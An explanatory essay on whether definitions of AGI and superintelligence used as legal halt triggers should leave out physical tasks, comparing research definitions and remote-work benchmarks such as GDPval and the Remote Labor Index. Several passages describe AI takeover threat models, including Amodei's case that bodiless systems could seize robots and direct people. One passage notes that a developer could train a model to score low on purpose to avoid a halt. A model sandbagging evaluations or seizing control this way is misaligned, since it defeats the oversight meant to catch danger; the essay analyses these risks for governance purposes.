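# Leaving physical tasks out of the definition of superhuman AI

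## What it means to leave physical tasks out of a threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at roughly human level across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that exceeds humans across most or all of the domains that a definition names. Many definitions of either term count only work of the mind, or work at a computer, and leave out tasks that need a body. Under a definition with this physical exclusion, a system that beats experts at all desk work but cannot reliably load a dishwasher is AGI and perhaps a superintelligence, though it may be neither if physical tasks count.

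The label "superhuman AI" matters in practice where a law or treaty uses it as a halt trigger, a condition that, once met, obliges developers or states to stop training or deploying AI systems. Several proposed international halts set their threshold by cognitive ability, so a disembodied system, one that acts only through digital channels and has no robot body of its own, could trigger them. Whether it should depends largely on how much such a system could do in the physical world by using people or robots.

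Older descriptions of the goal included physical tasks. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would soon read Shakespeare and grease a car, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* recounts. The later "coffee test", often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, trace the term AGI to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who wanted systems usable in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence.

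Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions lost this connection once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Roboticists call this pattern Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often easily do reasoning that people find hard but struggle with movement that people find easy. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Slow progress in robotics may be a fair reason for a researcher who wants to track progress to narrow the definition, but it has no bearing on whether a system without a body is dangerous, so a halt trigger that uses the same definition needs a separate argument for leaving out physical tasks.

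### Cognitive tasks, remote work and non-physical occupations

Writers often treat three different boundaries as the same. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives two definitions in its undated briefing *AGI*. The first is the common one, a system that matches or exceeds humans on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The second, which the briefing uses from then on, is AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that last months. The two definitions may end up covering the same systems, but this isn't guaranteed.

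A cognitive task is one whose difficulty lies in perceiving, reasoning, remembering, planning or communicating, not in moving matter. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind define "cognitive" more simply, as non-physical. In their scheme, physical skill makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. They allow that a system may need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. Developing AGI could then involve robots, though the test for AGI would still leave out physical tasks.

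A threshold that leaves out physical tasks can miss large gaps in a system's abilities. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which proposes scoring AI with measures drawn from human intelligence testing, describes a hypothetical system that scores 95% but lacks motor control, a sense of touch and the ability to find its way around real places. *Physical AI* (2026) uses a separate term, "Physical AGI", for a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action and solves unfamiliar real-world problems about as well as capable humans do.

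Remote work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and a network connection, however difficult the task. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" along these lines. It has no body, but it has every interface available to a person working virtually. It can still do a lot in the physical world by using a computer to control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment, direct experiments, order materials and give instructions to people.

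Economists have drawn a similar boundary to establish which jobs people could do from home. Dingel and Neiman, of the University of Chicago, used surveys in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. They ruled a job out if, for example, it required daily work outdoors or if operating vehicles was very important to it. A table from the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists their cutoffs, including a score of 4.00 for handling and moving objects and for exposure to disease or infection. A second classification in the same table has no disease criterion. Criteria for where people can work transfer badly to AI. The risk of infection is a sound reason why some health workers cannot work from home, but machines don't fall ill, and exposure to disease is no measure of how hard the work is for a robot.

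The third boundary applies to whole jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding version, which requires a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition excludes both primarily physical occupations and the physical tasks within the remaining ones.

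Whether a job that mixes digital and physical tasks counts as digital depends on the share of each. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which describes an OpenAI benchmark, used a language model to label every task in an occupation as digital or non-digital. It weighted the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency, and classed the occupation as predominantly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total. The resulting list includes registered nurses, pharmacists, and shipping, receiving and inventory clerks. The benchmark tests only work that a person can do on a computer, so a model could match nurses on it without being able to turn a patient in bed.

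Whether surgery, driving, laboratory work and teleoperation (steering a robot from a distance) count as physical tasks depends on where the boundary is drawn. The classifications below follow from the definitions above, but no source has tested them.

| Work | Cognitive tasks | Remote work | Mainly non-physical occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Diagnosis and planning inside, cutting and suturing outside | Outside, unless the surgeon operates through a robot | Depends on the count of tasks; the operation itself drops out in any case |
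| Driving | Inside if the test is where the difficulty lies, outside if "cognitive" means non-physical | Outside by the vehicle rule of Dingel and Neiman | Outside |
| Laboratory work | Design and interpretation inside, bench work outside | Inside where a computer runs the equipment or a technician takes instructions | Probably inside for many scientists, outside for many technicians |
| Teleoperating a robot | Outside where the hard part is manipulation | Inside | Unclear: the operator sits at a desk and moves objects |

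Driving and teleoperation are hard to classify. Pressing a pedal takes little skill, and driving is hard mostly because the driver has to see and predict what other people will do. A boundary based on difficulty would therefore include driving in the threshold, while the other two would exclude it. The reverse is true of teleoperation, because its hard part is often manipulation, which in robotics means handling objects with hands or grippers, but the operator needs only a screen, some controls and a connection.

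Some people could do the opening case's task, loading a dishwasher, from a desk by steering a robot in somebody else's kitchen. If a definition requires an AI to match people at *all* remote work, and teleoperation counts, the AI has to load the dishwasher at least as well as a skilled operator with the same robot. A drafter who chooses "remote work" to keep robotics out therefore has to exclude teleoperation by name or count only work whose product is digital.

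### Performance tests and consequence tests

All three boundaries belong to performance tests, which are definitions that compare an AI with humans task by task. For example, Morris and colleagues propose a scale whose top level, superintelligence, means outperforming 100% of humans across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A system qualifies once it demonstrates this ability, even if no one deploys it.

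A consequence test defines a threshold by what an AI could bring about, such as disabling a government, regardless of the skills it uses. Less dramatic versions use economic results. METR lists definitions that require $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output, and the related idea of "transformative AI", which would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* reviews 101 definitions across 69 terms and sorts them by the form of the system, the pathway to it, its impact on society and its critical capabilities. Definitions based on societal impact are consequence tests almost by their nature. Those based on critical capabilities are consequence tests only if they name a harm rather than a skill. The review judges that regulation is usually better focused on impacts or capabilities than on the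 technology's inner form.

It is not obvious how to exclude physical tasks from a consequence test, because the test has no list of tasks to remove them from. A robot body matters only if the AI needs one to produce the consequence. An AI that could disable a government by breaking into networks and paying people to act meets the test without one. If the harm would take thousands of reliable robots, the AI does not meet the test until it can get them. Economic versions of the test may implicitly require robots, since 10% growth in world output would probably take machines that build and carry things as well as software that plans.

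This makes a consequence test attractive for a halt, since the trigger is then tied directly to the danger. But the danger is hard to prove in advance. Profits and growth can be measured only after they occur, so a trigger based on them comes too late to prevent anything. If the trigger is instead what an AI *could* do, someone has to show that it could cause a catastrophe without letting it cause one. Examiners can run a performance test before a system is released. Morris and colleagues favour potential over deployment for a related reason, which is that deployment brings in legal and social hurdles that have little to do with ability. However, a performance test shows only how the system compares with people, and someone still has to argue from that comparison that the system is dangerous.

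### Halting too early and halting too late

Leaving physical tasks out of the threshold shortens the list of things a system must be able to do to trigger a halt, so the halt tends to come sooner. This makes it less likely that a dangerous system is developed before the halt, but more likely that a system triggers the halt without posing the kind of danger it is meant to prevent. In that case, people lose the research, medicines and income that further development would have brought.

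Which error is worse depends on how much the lack of physical skills would limit a system. Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to the claim that a data centre full of superhuman systems could take over the world. He answers that such systems could take control of existing robotic infrastructure, such as self-driving cars, and speed up robotics research, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of someone they have never met. If he is right, a trigger that requires physical skills would come late. If robots and human helpers prove slow, unreliable or easy to cut off, a purely cognitive trigger could stop development well before the danger arrives. Amodei does not himself conclude that development should halt at this level. He wants rules that impose the least burden necessary, and would support much more significant action only on stronger evidence of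 imminent danger.

The Institute for Law & AI calls the underlying problem "governance misspecification". It occurs when a legal term is a poor proxy for the law's goal, either because lawmakers misunderstood the technology at the start or because the technology later changed and the term no longer fit. In the institute's example, US export controls in the 1990s initially set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.

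A threshold relative to human ability would not age in quite this way, because human ability changes slowly. But the danger posed by an AI at that threshold can still change. If cheap, capable robots became common, an AI could do more harm with the same score on cognitive tasks, and a cognitive threshold that was once triggered too early might be triggered too late.

### A worked example with 20 domains

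The effect of excluding physical tasks depends on how many domains the definition requires, and definitions differ widely on this. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel on which a level-four agent operates across most human cognitive task domains and a level-five agent can handle all of them. Together, the number of domains required and the choice about physical tasks can determine whether robotics affects the date of a halt.

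Suppose a treaty names 20 domains of human work, 14 cognitive and 6 physical, and counts them equally. Suppose also that AI masters the cognitive ones first.

If "most" means more than half, the trigger requires 8 of the 14 cognitive domains with the exclusion and 11 of all 20 domains without it. Since 11 is less than 14, a system with no physical skill can set off either version. The only effect of the exclusion is to bring the halt forward by three cognitive domains, and progress in robotics does not affect either date.

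If "essentially all" means 95%, the trigger with the exclusion requires all 14 cognitive domains, because 95% of 14 is 13.3 and 13 would fall short. Without the exclusion, it requires 19 of all 20 domains, so AI must also master at least five of the six physical ones. A system that surpassed every expert in all 14 cognitive domains would not meet the trigger until robots had mastered those five, whether that took two years or thirty.

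With *c* cognitive domains, *p* physical ones and a required share *t*, the version without the exclusion requires at least *t*(*c* + *p*) domains. Cognitive skill alone is enough if *t* is at most *c*/(*c* + *p*), here 14/20, or 70%, and above that share physical skill is needed too.

| Share required | With the exclusion (of 14) | Without it (of 20) | Fewest physical domains in the version without it |
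|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| At least 70% | 10 | 14 | 0 |
| At least 80% | 12 | 16 | 2 |
| At least 90% | 13 | 18 | 4 |
| At least 95% | 14 | 19 | 5 |

The effect of the exclusion also depends on the order of progress. A system that qualified in all six physical domains but only five of the 14 cognitive ones would have 11 of 20, which meets "most" if physical domains count. If they are excluded, it would have only five of the eight domains needed, so the exclusion would delay the halt. Moravec's paradox makes such a system unlikely.

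The 70% figure also depends on the invented list. If the treaty's drafters split manual work more finely, so that ten of the 20 domains were physical, the turning point would fall to 50%, and even "most" would require at least one physical domain. Weighting the domains by wages or hours worked would move it again. Once the definition includes physical tasks, whoever draws up the list has a good deal of control over when the halt comes, even without changing the words "most" or "essentially all".

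## Two research definitions that test only the mind

Two groups of researchers have published definitions of AGI, and both deliberately left out physical tasks. Treaty drafters could borrow either definition instead of inventing their own list of domains. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort AI systems into levels. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give each system a score out of 100.

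### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. They set five levels of performance above "No AI", the level for things like calculators.

| Level | Performance | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
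| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Apple's voice assistant |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, a program that plays Go |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins |

"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question, so a test of English writing compares the system only with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system qualifies for a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better on some. In September 2023 the DeepMind group rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" because it was competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics.

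The grid's narrow column covers any clearly scoped task, including physical ones, and Morris and colleagues expect a fully self-driving car to belong there at level 4 or 5. The general column covers only non-physical tasks. Physical ability is supposed to add to a system's generality, but a general system that learned to drive superbly would keep the same rating. Morris and colleagues do require general systems to have metacognitive skills, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help.

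They defend the exclusion only briefly, noting that most definitions already concentrate on cognitive tasks and that robots seem to lag behind. These points describe the field in 2023 more than they justify excluding physical tasks, and the defence would be much weaker if robots caught up.

The group also declines to name the tasks or the share of them that a system must pass. It expects the share to be very high, though probably below 100%, and hesitates to commit even to a rule such as 90%. With a share that high, whether physical tasks count matters a great deal. In the earlier example of 20 domains, a 90% trigger that counts physical work cannot go off until AI has mastered at least four of the six physical domains.

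Some of the same researchers have since begun to specify the tasks. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, problem solving, social cognition, and executive functions such as planning. They propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting the percentage of those people that each system beats in each faculty.

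The framework defines "generation" as producing outputs such as speech, text, motor movements and computer control. It therefore includes some movement, even though it is described as cognitive. The marks a system without a body would lose depend on how much of the generation score evaluators give to movement.

### A Definition of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. They base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory has shaped almost all major intelligence tests given one-on-one. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each broad ability into narrower ones. *From Checklists to Clusters* puts the number of broad abilities at about 16, and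 the AGI score uses ten of them.

Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, a system can earn up to four points for induction, two each for deduction and for working out what other people believe, and one each for planning and for adapting to an unstated rule. People grade the system by hand against descriptions of the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. Only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI under this definition.

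| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 5 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 58 |

GPT-5's total appears in the paper as both 58% and 57%, because the summary lists five points for working memory but the detailed results add up to four. Hendrycks and colleagues use 57% on their website. In August 2026 the site still showed only these two models, so the scores are a poor guide to what newer systems can do.

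Adding up points lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia because it can't store long-term memories. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) instead raises each score to a power *p*, averages the results and takes the *p*-th root. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, the weakest scores count for more, with *p* = 0 giving the geometric mean and *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. Fourati's final score averages over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%.

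These lower figures depend partly on how zeros are handled. A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one ten-thousandth would give the same profile about 25%.

The score also depends on the weights. *From Checklists to Clusters* criticises equal weights because they let a system without long-term memory score well, and offers an illustrative alternative that gives 14% to reasoning and 6% to speed. Yet that alternative gives only 7% to long-term storage, and it would raise GPT-5's score to about 65%. The same GPT-5 results can therefore produce a score of 24%, 58% or 65%, so a law that set its threshold at 60% would also need to specify the formula.

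The same arithmetic shows how much excluding physical skill affects the score. If evaluators added it as an eleventh ability with equal weight, a system with full marks in the other ten and zero in physical skill would score 91% by ordinary averaging and 28% by the geometric mean with Fourati's substitute for zero. Since the definition requires 100%, the system would no longer count as AGI under either method.

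### Mind, actuators and sensors

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". Actuators are the parts of a machine, such as motors, that produce movement. There is a good case for this exclusion, since a person who loses the use of a hand does not become less intelligent, and a test that marked an AI down for a clumsy gripper would partly measure the gripper.

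However, the published scores do not follow the principle strictly. GPT-4 received zero for visual and auditory processing because it could not process images or sound, which accounts for 20 of the 73 points it lost. It lost no points for lacking hands. A defender could reply that evaluators supply images as files, so the zero reflects missing processing rather than a poor camera. But evaluators could also give every system the same robot arm and score only how well the system controls it.

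A few items come close to testing movement. In one visual task, the system must work out which paths a zipper should follow to close a suitcase. Another item, worth one point, tests how quickly and accurately the system can move a pointer such as a virtual mouse. The boundary seems to depend on what a system can do through a computer, which is closer to remote work than to a pure test of the mind. The researchers also concede that their list omits kinesthetic abilities, which the psychologist Howard Gardner counts as a form of intelligence in his theory of multiple intelligences.

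### Older definitions that required action in the world

Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition did not exclude physical tasks. It required AI to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and also to be usable in industrial or military operations. Those operations involve physical work, so a system that could only answer questions would not qualify. But Gubrud's wording does not require the AI to have a body of its own. A system that ran a factory through existing machines, or planned for soldiers who did the fighting, might well qualify. Burnell and colleagues quote his sentence without the words "industrial or military", which makes it look much more like a modern cognitive definition.

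*What is AGI?*, a 2013 post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces the coffee test to a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak said nobody would ever build a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar house. In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned this into a test. The robot has to identify the coffee machine, work out what the buttons do and find the coffee in a cabinet. Most of these steps are perception and reasoning, so a robot could fail through poor thinking as easily as through poor handling.

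Melanie Mitchell argues in Scientific American that common definitions dropped the physical world after robots kept struggling. The dates only partly support this. According to Burnell and colleagues, Shane Legg, later a co-author of both DeepMind papers, suggested the term AGI to Goertzel in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article. Morris and colleagues describe the idea that Legg and Goertzel popularised as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. So a cognitive version existed early on, but Goertzel was still proposing physical tests a decade later, including a robot that enrols at a university and earns a degree. Mitchell may be right about which version became common, but the two coexisted for years.

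Passing a physical test doesn't guarantee that a system is general either. MIRI's post points out that an AI scientist in the 1960s might have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI. Google built one with what the post calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in the country in detail beforehand. Narrow systems can master physical tasks, as they did chess. The coffee test partly guards against this by using a house the robot has never seen, but it is still a single task.

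### Whether thinking needs a body

The main objection to both definitions is that some cognition depends on having a body, so a test of the mind alone is incomplete. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that planning depends on the body that will carry out the plan. A system cannot judge whether a route is feasible without knowing how much headroom it needs or whether the floor will bear its weight, and both depend on whether it is the size of a child or a truck. They add that language gives only an interpretation of the world. For example, any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on the experience of people who ate bananas of that shade.

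Neither example shows that the thinker needs its own body. An engineer can plan a crane's route from its specifications, and a language model can learn about bananas from what people have written. Tan and Jaiswal also define embodiment to include virtual environments, so a system that learned in a simulator might count as embodied without controlling a robot.

Morris and colleagues answer the claim about learning by treating a body as something a system might need to acquire a skill, not as part of the test. Even if developers had to use robots to produce a cognitive skill, examiners could still test that skill without a robot. Similarly, practice on the road may help a candidate understand stopping distances, but the candidate needs no car to answer questions about them in a written driving exam.

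Tan and Jaiswal make an argument that the DeepMind reply does not settle. They anticipate the objection that navigation and motor control belong to robotics, not AGI. They answer that the same reasoning would also allow removing vision and language until AGI meant only abstract learning, planning and reasoning, and that decades of earlier AI research showed that such abstractions oversimplify the problem. This argument is stronger against *A Definition of AGI*, which awards 20 points for sight and hearing and none for touch, than against a grid that excludes physical tasks.

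Tan and Jaiswal also expect that, because researchers have no agreed test for AGI, most of them will remain unconvinced until an AI has operated a robot successfully for a long time in uncontrolled surroundings, where events are unpredictable and nobody can replay them. Mitchell similarly writes in Scientific American that a machine that does well on an exam designed for people may not be able to do what a person with a similar score could do.

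The results so far are mixed. In 2023 Tan and Jaiswal cited poor common sense as a sign of what language models lacked. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 full marks for common sense, on questions such as what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. But GPT-5 received no points for visual reasoning, which includes rotating shapes mentally and the zipper task. Experience with a body might help with this, and so might more training on images and video, but the scores don't show which would.

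For a halt trigger, the claim that thinking needs a body matters less than the point about evidence. If the claim is true, a system that has learned without a body will fail the cognitive test, so leaving out physical tasks will do less to bring the halt forward. If the claim is false, it gives no reason to add those tasks. The point about evidence is relevant because a system that did well only on tests could trigger a halt without being able to do much in the world.

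### From a measure of progress to a legal trigger

Morris and colleagues hoped that shared definitions would help regulators set clear criteria, but using a test to trigger a halt would change developers' incentives. Developers usually want a high score, so researchers design safeguards against inflated ones. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on similar ones. Burnell and colleagues want private test sets and independent auditors. If a high score triggered a halt, a developer would have a reason to want a low one, and private questions would not stop it from training a model to answer badly. Independent auditors would help more if they could examine the model's behaviour outside the test.

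A developer could also dispute the result. Under the DeepMind scheme, it could show that a system is *not* AGI at a given level just by finding some tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Researchers can use such tasks to decide what to work on next, but a company facing a halt would go looking for them. Morris and colleagues also want a "living benchmark" that testers can add new tasks to. This keeps a research measure up to date, but in a treaty it would let the testers move the threshold.

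The treatment of workarounds is harder to carry over into law. Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long prompts and external search tools as "capability contortions" that hide a model's lack of memory. That makes sense in a study of the mind, but someone worried about danger would care whether a system can keep track of a plan, even if it does so in a file of notes. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, and there is good reason to do the same for a halt trigger. This reasoning may also apply to physical tasks, since robots and human helpers could be workarounds for missing hands.

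Neither group treats AGI as the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Morris and colleagues expect concerns about existential risk to arise mostly at their top two levels, and they stress that risk also depends on who uses a system, for what task, and how much autonomy it has. Hendrycks and colleagues list several other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including one that can engineer a pathogen able to cause a pandemic and one that can carry out sophisticated cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure. Both are defined more by consequences than by a score on ten abilities. A system that could do either might still have no long-term memory. That would cap its score at 90%, so a rule triggered by AGI would not cover it.

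## OpenAI's charter and the tests of remote work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by work instead of mental abilities, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person to direct every step. The definition doesn't limit economically valuable work to what people do at a desk, so cleaning, nursing, building and driving all count.

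The idea of judging machines by the jobs they can do is older than the charter. In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", which AI programs would pass once they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He suggested measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. His test covers more work than the charter, because the charter's "most" allows systems to fail at some jobs, while his test counts a roofer's job as much as an accountant's. But it sets a lower standard of quality, since the charter requires systems to outperform people.

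### How much work a system could do from home

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely at home. Those jobs account for 46% of US wages, because they typically pay more than the rest. A system that outperformed people in all of these jobs, and in no others, would still fall short of "most", since it would be 13 percentage points below half of jobs and 4 below half of wages.

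According to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, Dingel and Neiman see the 37% figure as an upper bound on the share of jobs that people can plausibly do entirely from home. A lower share would widen the gap. The gap is also wider in poorer countries, where they found a smaller share of such jobs. A treaty that counted the world's jobs would therefore require a system to do more physical work than a treaty that counted only American jobs.

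An important limitation here is that the estimate classifies whole occupations. If nurses cannot work from home, nursing adds nothing to the 37%, even though writing a care plan is desk work. If *h* is the share of all work that is in jobs people can do from home, and *s* is the share of work in all other jobs that isn't physical, a system that did both kinds of work would cover *h* + *s*(1 − *h*) of all work. The table uses some invented values of *s* and assumes that the home-based jobs involve no physical work.

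| Share of the other jobs' work that needs no body | Total, counting every job equally | Total, counting by wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 37.0% | 46.0% |
| 10% | 43.3% | 51.4% |
| 20% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| 30% | 55.9% | 62.2% |

The total exceeds one half when *s* is above about 7% measured by wages, or about 21% measured by jobs. The wage threshold is low, since it is easy to believe that nurses and shop managers spend a fourteenth of their day on paperwork. The charter doesn't specify whether "work" means whole jobs or tasks. Its definition seems to require a body if it means whole jobs, but may not if it means tasks.

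Adding up shares of jobs or wages also ignores how much one job depends on another. Dingel and Neiman warn in an article for CEPR, a network of economists, that their figures do not translate directly into shares of output. People may be more or less productive at home, and jobs they can do at home are probably worth more alongside jobs they can't. An architect's drawings, for example, lose most of their value if nobody can build from them.

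The estimate also dates from April 2020, when the economists wanted to know how much work could continue during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it reflects how employers organised jobs at the time.

Even an up-to-date estimate would cause problems in a halt trigger, because AI could change how earnings are split between desk work and physical work. If AI did desk work for almost nothing, pay for that work would probably fall, and physical work would make up a larger share of earnings. A system could then get better at desk work while moving further from outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". Drafters could avoid this by using wages from a year before AI had much effect on them.

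### The Remote Labor Index

Other researchers have tested AI only on jobs that people do at a computer, which avoids the question of physical work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI systems projects that freelancers had already completed. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, built the test with the data company Scale AI.

The researchers started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and removed those that did not suit a standard test. They first excluded projects that require physical labour, such as local photography. They also removed work that needs a team or conversations with the client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. They excluded content writing because AI could already do many of those projects, so testing them would have revealed little.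 Excluding content writing makes AI look worse at remote work than it is, but leaving out teamwork and clients probably makes it look better.

For most of the projects, the researchers bought past work from freelancers, including the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the finished product. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture, product design and game development. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than about 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633.

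Many of these projects are one stage of a physical job. In one, the designer has to plan a new bathroom and arrange the furniture in an apartment. The client supplies a floor plan, site photographs and measurements, and the brief leaves a contractor to verify the dimensions on site. The test therefore covers only the design work, and leaves out measuring the apartment beforehand and installing the bathroom afterward.

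Three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass. In the first results, the best system, an AI agent called Manus, reached 2.5%, and GPT-5 reached 1.7%. Manus earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%. Many failures were basic, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

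Scores have since risen quickly, though the best system still failed about five projects in six. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which dates the update to July, gives a slightly higher figure for Fable 5, 16.1%.

Part of the rise comes from more generous test conditions. In 2025 the testers' own computer-use setup stopped after an hour by default. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run. A law that used such a score would have to specify the time, tools and budget as well as the percentage.

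It would also have to specify the judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models, but it then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%. Human judges scored both below 15%, so a halt trigger set at that level would have caught the models only if it used the automated scores. GPT-5.5's bathroom picture shows how the two kinds of judge can disagree. The model had made the picture with an image generator, and anyone who opened the accompanying 3D file would have found a crude, untextured shape.

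The results also complicate definitions such as METR's, which requires AI to handle projects that last months. On the Remote Labor Index, systems did not do worse on projects that took people longer. They took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. How long a project takes a person may therefore be a poor guide to whether AI can do it, at least across such varied work.

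### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark, GDPval, starts from occupations instead of a freelance market. Patwardhan and colleagues selected the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those that counted as predominantly digital under their 60% rule. This gave them 44 occupations, whose workers together earn $3 trillion a year. Besides lawyers and software developers, the list in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes concierges, recreation workers, private detectives and first-line supervisors of police.

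These jobs involve plenty of physical work, but the test's tasks leave it out. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, and each task had to end in something a computer can produce, such as a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which the supervisor of a private investigation firm writes a report on an insurance claim. The test supplies two reports from field investigators, so the work outside the office has already been done.

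The first version of the GDPval paper called its test items "economically valuable tasks", a phrase close to the charter's. Patwardhan and colleagues call them "knowledge-work tasks" in the abstract of the version they published at a 2026 conference. The newer wording is more accurate and makes it harder to mistake a high score for progress across the whole economy.

Experts from the same occupation grade the results by ranking two or more pieces of work without being told which came from a person. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Two experts agree 71% of the time, so the rankings can depend considerably on taste. The experts could sometimes guess the source, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

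Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, where graders judged its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. Brand and Burnham, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, give GPT-5.2 Pro the top score in February 2026, at 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Whether ties count matters because, under the charter, systems must *outperform* people. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%, so it passed the halfway mark only if ties count.

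A newer ranking cannot update that figure. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Opus 4.8 first on its own version of GDPval, with a rating of 1890. Brand and Burnham explain that an AI judge produces these ratings by comparing models only with one another, not with human work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) widens the set of tasks, adding 83 from 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. These tasks are longer and come with more reference files, but the paper's results still use OpenAI's 220 public tasks.

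In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests cover remote work. Brand and Burnham attribute the difference to the longer projects in the index and to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and the makers of the index removed similar work for being too easy. If a treaty's trigger were "most remote work", AI could therefore be close to meeting it or far from it, depending on the test.

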